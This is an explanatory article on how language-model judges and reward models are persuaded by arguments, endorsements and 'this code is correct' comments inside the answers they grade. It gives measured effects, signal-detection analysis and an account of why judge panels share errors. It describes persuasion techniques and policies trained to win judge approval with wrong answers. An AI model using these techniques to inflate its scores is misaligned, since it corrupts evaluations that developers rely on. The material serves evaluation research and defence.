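# How language-model judges are persuaded by arguments inside the text they evaluate

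## What a model judge is and what it means to persuade one

A model judge is a language model that reads a text and scores it, accepts or rejects it, or compares it with another. The text is usually an answer that another language model wrote. Developers turned to model judges because chat assistants produce long, open-ended answers that a simple program cannot mark, and expert human graders are slow and expensive. RAND, the American research institute, gives this reason in a report on automated grading. It also lists the known faults of model judges: bias, low robustness, and poor agreement with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

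One fault of model judges is that they can give the same answer a better verdict when the text around it argues for it, explains it or declares it correct. An *embedded argument* is any such supporting text inside the material being evaluated. Whoever writes the answer usually writes the argument too, and can make it sound convincing even if the answer is wrong.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, includes an arithmetic example. Someone walks 40 minutes a day for 5 days, and a model gives the total as 205 minutes instead of 200.

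### The forms a judge takes

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use a model judge, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists all three. In single-answer (or "pointwise") scoring, the judge receives the question and the answer 205 and returns a number, for example between 0 and 5. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers, such as 205 and 200, and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives the correct answer, 200, so it only has to compare 205 with that. *JudgeStealer* (2026) adds a listwise form, in which the judge ranks a set of answers.

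Judges do much better with a reference. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, ten maths questions with the candidate answers in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found that, across 11 open models, a reference raised the average agreement of single-answer scores with human preferences from 67.8% to 73.6%. A *reference-free judge*, which doesn't have the correct answer, has to work out the truth from the question, its own knowledge and the text it is judging, so an argument embedded in that text can affect its verdict. Unfortunately, people most want a judge's opinion when nobody has written down the correct answer.

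A *reward model* is a judge whose score serves as the training signal for another model, the *policy*. The older kind takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers so that it scores the preferred answer in each pair higher. It outputs no reasons, and its standards come from its training data rather than from a prompt that someone could read. An ordinary chat model can do the same job without special training. One baseline in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a general-purpose model's rating of an answer as the reward, without giving the model a reference answer or a marking scheme.

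Newer reward models write text before they give a score. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge compares a policy's answer with a high-quality reference, writes its reasoning and a critique, and names a winner. Developers can also train a generative judge with rewards. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) outputs two helpfulness scores and a forced ranking. It earns 4 points for the correct ranking, loses half a point if its scores contradict its ranking, and loses 8 points if software cannot parse its verdict, with further penalties for poorly calibrated scores. The reward depends only on the verdict, not on what led the judge to it.

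A debate judge reads arguments from two advocates for different answers, say 205 and 200, and decides between them. In a *consultancy*, a single advocate argues for an assigned answer. In both, the judge must decide mostly from the arguments.

The verdicts have four main uses. Benchmarks use them to rank systems. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) observes that labs increasingly ask another model whether a new model writes better stories. Training uses them as rewards or as preference data, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise verdicts with preference data and single scores with reward modelling. Deployed systems use them to pick the highest-scoring of several generated answers, the "best-of-N" selection that *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines. Oversight uses them to watch other models at work, as in the continuous compliance monitoring that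 *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes.

### One wrong answer in three versions

Suppose a reference-free judge scores three versions of a response, all with the same wrong answer, 205. The first gives only the answer. The second adds a one-sentence endorsement, perhaps a claim that an expert approved it. The third instead gives a fluent derivation, which explains that the walks repeat daily, sets up the multiplication and arrives at 205 in the style of a worked solution. In the example that Hwang and colleagues give, where the solution already showed its short calculation, adding a one-sentence endorsement raised the judge's score from 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5.

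The vouching sentence contains nothing the judge can check, but the derivation contains steps, at least one of which must be false. A careful judge ought therefore to find the third version *easier* to reject than the first.

Three rates describe what a judge does with such material:

- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Accepting 205 adds to it.
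- The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Accepting 200 adds to it.
- The *flip rate* is the share of correct rejections that turn into acceptances when someone adds an embedded argument. If the judge rejects the bare 205 and accepts it with the derivation, that is one flip.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback too. Only about 7.5% of the human-labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75% would be right about 91% of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.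 *SLMJury* (2026) found a milder lean towards acceptance in its three best small judges, where roughly 60–65% of errors were acceptances of wrong answers.

To measure the effect of an argument, experimenters use a *paired design*, in which they hold the question, the answer and its correctness fixed and change only the surrounding text. Comparing answers that happen to have explanations with answers that don't would not isolate the effect, since the explained answers might come from better models or belong to easier questions. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a paired design to questions about images. Its main set had 96 wrong and 84 right answers, and 14 reference-free judges saw each answer with and without an explanation. Converted from the paper's rejection rates, the results show that a plain explanation raised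 the average FPR from 57.6% to 70.3% and the average TPR from 76.7% to 87.4%.

Pairing also makes it possible to count flips, which the change in FPR partly hides. Write F₀ for the FPR on bare answers, F₁ for the FPR with the argument, f for the flip rate, and g for the share of wrongly accepted answers that the judge now rejects, perhaps because the derivation exposed the mistake. Then

F₁ − F₀ = (1 − F₀)·f − F₀·g.

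In the figures from Cai and colleagues, the left side is 12.7 points, and the judges had correctly rejected 42.4% of the bare wrong answers. About 30% of those correct rejections must have flipped if no verdict went the other way, and more if any did. Judges also reversed many confident rejections, accepting 36–39% of the bare wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added.

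### Three neighbouring problems

Prompt injection is text inside an answer that orders the judge to do something, such as return the top mark whatever the answer contains. It works when a model fails to separate the material it is judging from the instructions it should follow. In principle, the judge can defend against it by obeying nothing in the answer, though that rule is hard to enforce. No such rule exists for embedded arguments, because reading the reasoning in an answer is part of the judge's job. The distinction is not always clear. A sentence that reminds the judge of its past verdicts and hints at a matching score is nearly a request, but it counts as an argument because it still offers a reason, even if a bad one. Tampering with the judge's own prompt is a separate kind of attack, because it requires access that the writer of an answer normally lacks.

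Pushback is a challenge to a verdict the judge has already given. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a conflicting answer, with reasoning, from another model. When the conflicting answer came as a user's follow-up, the models adopted it 56.1% of the time on average. When they saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one, they chose the conflicting answer 43.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. When the user only asserted what the answer should be, without reasoning, the models adopted it 84.5% of the time.

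In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 100 pairs of answers. The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when asked the same question again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. When the follow-up argued for the answer the judge had just rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed. When it argued for an answer chosen independently of the first verdict, 19.4% reversed, with no net movement towards the favoured answer. Evaluators can prevent these reversals by ending the conversation after the first verdict. An argument embedded in an answer has already had its effect by then, and removing it means cutting part of the answer.

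Layout and length can also change a judge's verdict without giving it a reason to prefer the answer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 only 8.7%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found less bias towards innocuous padding in stronger judges, with the measured bias falling from 0.547 in a very small Qwen model to roughly 0.13 in the much stronger MiniMax models. The MiniMax judges still changed 12–15% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so a pairwise test of persuasion has to randomise the order or it will partly measure the effect of position.

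*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates length and layout from authority and assertiveness in its list of 12 biases. This split is sensible, but some cues fit both groups. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), for example, mentions fake references and rich formatting together. A fake reference is an embedded argument because it claims that a source backs the answer, whereas formatting makes no claim. A control condition can separate the two effects. Cai and colleagues also attached generic filler that was shaped like an explanation but didn't support the particular answer. With the filler, only 10% of the "definitely incorrect" verdicts became acceptances, so the presence of extra text cannot account for most of the 36–39%.

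### When a judge ought to move

A model judge can be right to let an argument change its verdict. A judge that ignored all reasoning would be useless for proofs, medical opinions or code reviews, where the reasoning is much of what needs judging. If a judge is unsure about an answer of 200 given without reasoning, but accepts it when a correct derivation is added, it has done well. Arguments should persuade a judge more when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

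Kim and Khashabi's data allow a direct check, because in every case either the model's first answer or the rival answer was right, never both. When the follow-up contained only the rival answer, models accepted it 31.7% of the time if it was right and 16.4% if it was wrong. Adding the full reasoning raised those figures to 66.4% and 45.2%, gains of about 35 and 29 points. The reasoning therefore carried some information about which answer was right, but it also led models to accept many more wrong answers.

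The results were slightly worse on Cai and colleagues' image questions, where adding a plain explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 10.7 points and of wrong answers by 12.7. Raw points are a rough guide because acceptance of right answers started closer to 100%. For that reason, Cai and colleagues also separate a judge's *criterion* (how much apparent support an answer needs to be accepted) from its *discriminability* (how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones).

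The harm from persuading a judge also depends on how many of the verdicts or answers were right to begin with. In the Dutta and Moharir experiment, judges whose first verdicts were challenged reversed 54% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones, as measured by human preferences. Because 68% of the first verdicts were right, 64% of the reversals made things worse. Embedded arguments, by contrast, are more dangerous when most answers are wrong, as happens when a policy trains on problems it mostly cannot solve. If 800 of 1,000 answers are wrong and explanations have the average effect that Cai and colleagues measured, the judge accepts about 21 more right answers and about 102 more wrong ones.

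## What theory predicts about a judge that is shown the answer

Signal detection theory, long used to study human perception, gives exact formulas for a judge's criterion and discriminability. Readers can use these formulas to work out which of the two changed when Cai and colleagues showed explanations to the judges they tested.

### Criterion and discriminability

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the standard model, in which an observer collects evidence and reports a signal whenever the amount of evidence exceeds a threshold. For a judge, the signal is a correct answer, reporting a signal means accepting the answer, and the evidence is how well supported the answer looks.

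Right answers look better supported than wrong ones on average, but both vary. Suppose their levels of apparent support form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a negative c means a lenient judge. With the midpoint at zero, right answers centre on d′/2, wrong answers centre on −d′/2, and the judge accepts whatever lies above c. It follows that

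z(TPR) = d′/2 − c and z(FPR) = −d′/2 − c.

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives the two formulas:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

A judge that accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A judge that accepts both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, however strict or lenient it is. The averages for Cai and colleagues' 14 judges work out as follows:

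| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| TPR | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| z(FPR) | 0.192 | 0.533 |
| z(TPR) | 0.729 | 1.146 |
| d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

With an explanation, the criterion falls by 0.38, while d′ rises by less than 0.1. If only the criterion had moved, the formulas would give a TPR of 86.6% and an FPR of 71.6%, within about a point of the actual figures. The formulas also explain why the raw percentage points made the result look worse than it was. The bell curve is thin close to 100%, so the same shift adds fewer points there.

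Cai and colleagues computed c and d′ for each judge and found mean changes of −0.39 in c and +0.04 in d′. The interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so explanations might still help or harm discriminability a little. d′ was low to begin with, at 0.54, which means that a randomly chosen right answer looks better supported than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 65% of the time.

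A fall in c can mean either that the judges lowered their standards or that their standards stayed the same and the explanation made every answer, right or wrong, look 0.38 standard deviations better supported. Acceptance rates would be the same in both cases, because they depend only on how far the threshold lies from each curve. If explanations always add the same amount of apparent support, a developer can restore the old error rates by raising the threshold by that amount, but no fixed threshold will work if a writer can add more support by arguing better.

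The small rise in d′ in the table could also come from the assumption of equal widths. If apparent support varied about 1.2 times as much among wrong answers as among right ones, a moving threshold alone would account for the whole rise. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a variant for curves of unequal width, which estimates the ratio of the widths by using confidence ratings as several thresholds.

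The theory does not predict which way an embedded argument moves the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came alone, and others with increasingly elaborate accounts of how an assistant had checked them. The judges accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong recommendations whatever the account. When the reviews had no label naming the restaurant, acceptance of correct recommendations fell from 61% without an account to 40% with the most elaborate one. With acceptance counted as the positive response, c rose from 0.94 to 1.58, so the judges became more reluctant to accept, and d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68.

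Two features of that experiment probably made the judges more suspicious. The prompt told them that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, and they were always shown a review exposing the mistake. The d′ values are also somewhat uncertain, because with so few false acceptances they depend heavily on the statistical correction for extreme rates. Most of the effect came from three open-weight models, and it was much smaller in two Claude models. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that more argument always leads to more acceptance.

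### From false acceptances to an inflated pass rate

A benchmark or training run usually records only the share of answers that the judge accepted. That share mixes right answers with wrong ones:

share accepted = accuracy·TPR + (1 − accuracy)·FPR.

Subtracting the accuracy gives the *judge–truth gap*, the measure that Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses to audit judges:

gap = (1 − accuracy)·FPR − accuracy·(1 − TPR).

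The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer. FPR and TPR are then both 1, and the gap equals 1 − accuracy, the share of answers that are wrong.

Here is the gap, in percentage points, for a judge with Cai and colleagues' average rates and policies of three different strengths:

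| Policy's accuracy | Gap without explanations | Gap with plain explanations | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +41 | +54 | 80 |
| 50% | +17 | +29 | 50 |
| 90% | −15 | −4 | 10 |

The same judge overstates the accuracy of a weak policy and understates that of a strong one. Without explanations, it overstates the accuracy of any policy that is right less than about 71% of the time. With plain explanations, that threshold rises to about 85%. In the bottom row, explanations bring the pass rate closer to the policy's true accuracy, although the judge is hardly any better at spotting mistakes, because the answers it wrongly accepts now offset more of the ones it wrongly rejects. A small gap between pass rate and true accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a judge is good.

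The bound can't be violated in its basic form, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A judge can accept at most 100% of the answers, so the gap between the share it accepts and the policy's accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy. A testable version calculates the ceiling from the policy's accuracy before training. The gap could exceed that ceiling if training made the policy less accurate. In the most exposed of Zhou's training runs, the gap reached 73.5 points, below the ceiling of 79.1, and accuracy barely changed.

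Weak policies are more exposed to the judge's false positives because more of their answers are wrong. Training makes this worse. If a policy gets four in five answers wrong and can't easily learn to solve the problems, most of the reward it can still gain comes from getting the judge to accept wrong answers. Hard tasks are often hard for the judge too, and a judge that can't solve a problem has less basis for doubting a fluent derivation. The table leaves out this effect because it uses the same rates in every row.

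The important factor is how hard the task is for the particular policy. On difficult competition mathematics, a small Qwen model that could reason at length was right 64% of the time, and Zhou measured a gap of only 8.6 points before any training. On grade-school problems, a Qwen model of the same size was right only 21% of the time because the answer format suppressed its reasoning. Zhou therefore suggests ranking set-ups before training by a risk score, which is the judge's initial false-positive rate multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong.

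An acceptance also means little when most answers are wrong. If 20% of a policy's answers are right, an acceptance from the average judge raises the chance that an answer is right to 25%, or to 24% when all the answers come with explanations. With d′ this low, the criterion that would minimise mistakes is about +2.6, which would reject nearly every answer. The judges' criterion was −0.46 without explanations, and explanations lowered it further.

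### A judge that answers for itself

Zhou's remedy changes what an acceptance depends on. The judge works out its own answer without using the candidate, and accepts the candidate only if the two match exactly. Its FPR then can't exceed its own error rate. The proof is short:

1. Take a question on which the candidate is wrong, such as the walking problem with 205 in place of 200.
2. The judge accepts only if its own answer is also 205.
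3. If its own answer is 205, the judge has got the question wrong too. Every false acceptance is therefore also an error by the judge.
4. The judge can make other errors, such as answering 240, and it then rejects the candidate. False acceptances are therefore no more common than the judge's errors.

The false positive rate (FPR) is at most 1 − solve accuracy, where solve accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right among those the candidate gets wrong. The embedded argument has no effect at the second step, because a judge that has already settled on 200 must only compare that number with the candidate's 205, however good the derivation of 205 is.

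These steps would hold even if the judge looked at the candidate while solving, since copying 205 would count as an error by the judge. Independence matters when someone measures solve accuracy separately, by giving the judge the same questions without candidates. That blind accuracy applies to the judging task only if the candidate doesn't influence the judge's answer. An FPR above the blind error rate therefore means that either the candidate changed the judge's answer or the judge wasn't deciding by an exact match.

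Zhou applies this test to a judge that could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so the ceiling on the share of wrong answers it accepts is 7%. When told to solve each problem before scoring the candidate, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, an excess of 0.649. From this excess, Zhou calculates that the candidate carries at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information about the judge's supposedly independent answer. The figure would be zero for a truly independent judge.

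This calculation assumes that the judge solved each problem and then compared answers, as Zhou acknowledges. It also assumes that the judge could solve problems as well while judging as it could when solving was its only task, which is doubtful. Zhou's scoring judge had to return its verdict in a rigid format of at most 256 tokens. When the same model answered the same questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, it was right only about 30% of the time. If the verdict format impaired the judge that much, the real ceiling on its FPR was 70% or more, and an FPR of 71.9% would be almost no evidence that it relied on the candidate answer, because it might just have lacked room to reason. A fair test would have to measure solve accuracy under the same limits as the judging.

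The bound helps only when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Two sound proofs or two good summaries will rarely be identical, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future research.

The other weak point is errors that the judge shares with the policy. Suppose a policy gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and the judge gets 70 wrong. If the judge's errors are spread evenly across all the questions, about 14 fall among the 200, and the ceiling is 7%. If all 70 fall there, because both models find the same problems hard, the ceiling is 35%. The theorem still holds, but a ceiling based on the judge's overall error rate of 7% would be five times too low. If the judge fails every question that the policy fails, the ceiling is 100% and the bound offers no protection.

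Even without shared errors, a judge of this kind accepts a right answer only when it can find that answer itself, so its TPR can't exceed its solve accuracy on those questions. If it can solve 40% of a set of hard problems, it will reject 60% of a perfect policy's answers. This limitation is especially serious when the policy is stronger than the judge. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but a judge that relies on exact matching can't take advantage of that or learn from a correct derivation.

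### Can a panel escape?

Zhou argues that several judges won't catch one another's mistakes if they all respond to the same thing. Zhou assumes that all the judges perceive the same plausibility in each wrong answer, that each judge accepts wrong answers more often the more plausible they are, and that the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent.

If three such judges each accept 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of polished ones, and wrong answers are split evenly between the two kinds, each judge has an FPR of 55%. If their mistakes were fully independent, all three would accept a wrong answer only 17% of the time (0.55³). But all three are more likely to accept polished answers, so even if their mistakes are independent within each kind, the rate is 37%, the average of 0.2³ and 0.9³. That is still lower than a single judge's 55%, but a policy that learns to polish all its wrong answers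 will get 73% of them (0.9³) past a panel that must accept unanimously.

On polished answers, at least two of the three judges accept 97% of the time, so the panel's majority vote is easier to fool than any one member. Zhou proves more generally that, under any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never hurts a candidate, the panel's false positive rate approaches 100% wherever every member's does.

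*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes the same problem in backup equipment, using the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which would be enough. If one has failed, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is p² plus the variance of the failure rate across conditions, where p is the average failure rate. The formula also fits any two of the judges above. Their average failure rate is 0.55 and the variance is 0.1225, so the chance that both fail is 0.55² + 0.1225, or 42.5%, which is the average of 0.2² and 0.9². In the worst case, both pumps always fail under some conditions and never fail under the others, so the second pump adds no protection.

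The philosophical literature on juries reaches a similar conclusion. Under Condorcet's classic theorem, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if the jurors are independent and fairly competent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, replace independence with a shared body of evidence and prove that the majority's accuracy then approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who are competent in general can be wrong more often than right on a misleading case, and that a larger jury is then more likely to reach the wrong verdict. A convincing derivation of a wrong answer is misleading evidence of this kind, and every judge on the panel reads it.

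Zhou's assumption that plausibility always raises acceptance doesn't hold for every model. Chen and colleagues found judges that became more likely to reject a recommendation as the supporting account grew longer, and two of Cai and colleagues' 14 judges didn't become more lenient when shown plausible explanations. A judge that is stricter with polished arguments would be a useful panel member if it rejected more wrong answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, though, the judges already rejected nearly all the wrong recommendations, so the additional rejections were mostly of right ones.

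The idea of a single shared signal is also too simple. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and found that judges agreed poorly about which worked best, with an agreement coefficient of 0.14 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. However, all 41 techniques reduced the average rejection of wrong answers by similar amounts, roughly 9 to 15 points, which left little difference for the judges to agree on. The low agreement is therefore only weak evidence that an argument that fools one judge on a panel might fail on another. The judges seem to share a general weakness for supporting text but differ in which styles affect them most.

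Language-model judges seem to share many of their errors even on tasks that don't involve persuasion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n/[1 + (n − 1)·correlation], the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

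Choosing judges from different companies may not fix this. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined judges from different companies, and shared question difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from independence. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. *SynthAVE* (2026) found somewhat more encouraging results in product labelling, where errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual judge. Neither study had anyone arguing for the wrong answer, so the correlations reflect the errors judges share before a policy is trained to exploit them. Zhou's judges read wrong answers from a policy trained to win the approval of one of them, and their acceptances correlated at 0.29 to 0.38. That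 is no higher than Kohli's average, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

A panel does better than independent judges would only if its members tend to accept different wrong answers. For two judges, the chance that both accept a wrong answer is the product of their false positive rates plus the covariance of their acceptance rates across wrong answers. Littlewood shows that deliberately different designs can in theory make that covariance negative, so that each judge tends to reject the wrong answers that the other accepts. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes this as unlikely in practice, at least for software. It also seems unlikely for judges that all read the same answer and argument and differ only in which company trained them.

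Giving the panel's members different evidence is more promising. One judge could see the bare answer without the argument, another could run the code, and a third could solve the problem blind. Under a unanimity rule, the panel's FPR can't exceed that of its strictest member, so a single member that the argument can't influence limits the FPR of the whole panel. A judge that sees just the bare answer would cap it at 57.6% on Cai and colleagues' averages, while a blind solver that got 93% of the relevant questions right would cap it at 7%. Each persuadable judge added to such a solver can reject a few more wrong answers, but will also reject some right ones.

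## Experiments that add persuasive sentences to a fixed answer

Some paired experiments add just a sentence in favour of a wrong answer. Hwang and colleagues did this with mathematics, using up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, which range from primary-school arithmetic to university-level statistics. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors in the arithmetic, logic or notation, and the researchers checked that the steps in each solution led coherently to its answer.

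Fourteen judges from OpenAI's GPT, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families then scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision. None of the judges was newer than April 2025, and they returned only a number, without any reasoning.

### Seven appeals in faulty maths solutions

The added sentences used seven techniques, with five wordings for each:

| Technique | What the sentence does | Score rose (of 24 cases) | Mean rise where it rose | Mean change, all 24 cases |
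|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Refers to the judge's past approval of similar work | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair treatment in return for effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Presents agreement as natural for a logical model | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Cites an expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
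| Majority | Cites wide agreement | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Admits flaws and pleads difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The 24 cases pair each of four judges (Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) with each of six benchmarks. The last column averages all the changes that Hwang and colleagues list for these judges, including decreases.

The other two columns of results overstate the techniques' effects. Any rise, however small, counts as a success, and the mean rise excludes cases where the score fell. A sentence that only added noise would raise the score in about 12 of 24 cases, so the results for majority and pity are not evidence of persuasion. Consistency and reciprocity raised the score almost every time, so those techniques did work.

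Even the successful techniques had small effects. The four judges gave the unaltered solutions about 3.5 out of 5 on average, so a rise of 3.55% is about an eighth of a point. The largest rise among these judges was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average went from 3.88 to 4.19 on one set of competition problems. In the walking example, one sentence added half a point, which is about four times the average effect of the best technique.

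The scores before the persuasive sentences were added are arguably more worrying than the increases afterwards. Every solution was wrong, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them more than 4 out of 5 on average, and GPT-4o, which gave the lowest scores of the four models, gave them about 3. These scores are partly justified, because they were also meant to reflect clarity and completeness.

The experiment included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether the appeals made the judges worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient. It also included no neutral sentence of the same length, like the filler Cai and colleagues used, so some of each rise may come from the extra text.

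Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't much safer. Scores rose more often for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion version, and more often for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o comparison is weak support, though, because the appeals lowered GPT-4o's scores by 0.7% on average. Its scores rose in 14 of 42 cases and fell in the other 28.

The five Qwen 2.5 judges allow a cleaner comparison of model sizes, and among them the effect of size depends on the technique. An expert's endorsement raised scores by an average of 8.6%, 5.4%, 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.9%, from the smallest model to the largest. Appeals to consistency showed no such pattern, with average rises of 3.7%, 8.5%, 7.9%, 2.4% and 4.0%. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 53% rise after an endorsement, comes from a one-billion-parameter Llama on a benchmark of only 40 questions. The same judge's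 scores rose by 3–5% on the other five benchmarks.

Two appeals together raised scores much more than one did. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, an appeal to consistency alone added 0.08 points on average and an appeal to identity alone added 0.05, but the two together added 0.27. Hwang and colleagues list only the ten most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair probably had a smaller effect. Still, all ten raised the average score by more than 5%.

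In a pairwise test, the same judge compared two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders, and only solution A contained an appeal. The consistency appeal raised A's share of wins from 36% to 42%, putting it ahead of B, whose share fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Nearly all of A's net gain came from ties, which suggests that the appeal mostly affected the verdict when the judge found the two solutions close in quality.

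### Bare claims of correctness and expertise

A one-line claim had a much larger effect on judges of code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human submission per problem. They removed the original comments, made one kind of change to the code, and asked judges without a reference solution to reason step by step before declaring it correct or incorrect.

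Four of the six changes add claims in comments. Three of these add a one-line comment stating that the code is correct, that an expert wrote it, or that a beginner wrote it. The fourth adds a set of comments that misdescribe the task. The other two changes affect only the form of the code. One replaces the variable names with random letters, and the other adds a function that the program never uses.

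The comment declaring the code correct had the following effects, averaged over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript:

| Judge | FPR without → with claim | TPR without → with claim | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.6% → 51.2% | 86.2% → 92.6% | −0.33 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.0% → 44.0% | 79.3% → 87.8% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% → 37.1% | 64.6% → 81.6% | −0.51 | +0.03 |
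| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.3% → 44.5% | 51.8% → 79.9% | −0.72 | +0.13 |

As with the explanations that Cai and colleagues tested, the criterion fell and discriminability hardly changed. The two strictest judges moved the most.

Oddly, a comment with no information in it works on judges that reason before they decide. This may be because the comment uses almost the same words as the favourable verdict. Moon and colleagues tried only one wording, so we can't tell from their data.

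Crediting the code to an expert changed the average FPR by only −1.6 to +2.3 points across the four judges. Crediting it to a beginner had a larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate, for example, fell by 12 points for correct code and 6 points for wrong code. Comments that misdescribed the task did more damage, cutting GPT-4o's TPR from 86% to 61%. These comments show how much weight judges give to text that has no effect on what a program does, though they aren't embedded arguments, because they count against the code.

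Experiments on claims need controls because changes to the code's form can also raise a judge's false positive rate (FPR). For Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, a claim that the code was correct raised the FPR from 36.5% to 48.2%, and random variable names raised it by the same amount. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages, but adding eight, which made the code about five times longer, raised Gemini's FPR on Python to 53.4%.

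Claims of expertise seem to matter more when there is no definite right answer. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs of long answers to everyday questions, with a note after each pair about who wrote them. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the note credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels therefore changed the rate by 18 points. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that an endorser's rank also affects models that answer multiple-choice questions in science, law and medicine, though those models weren't acting as judges.

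All the judges in these three experiments on maths, code and everyday questions date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* covers five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges compared 439 pairs of answers after reading a claim that 60–90% of people preferred the worse answer. The study counted a judge as biased only if the claim clearly changed more than 5 in 100 verdicts, beyond those that changed when the judge answered the same prompt again, and none of the five met that threshold.

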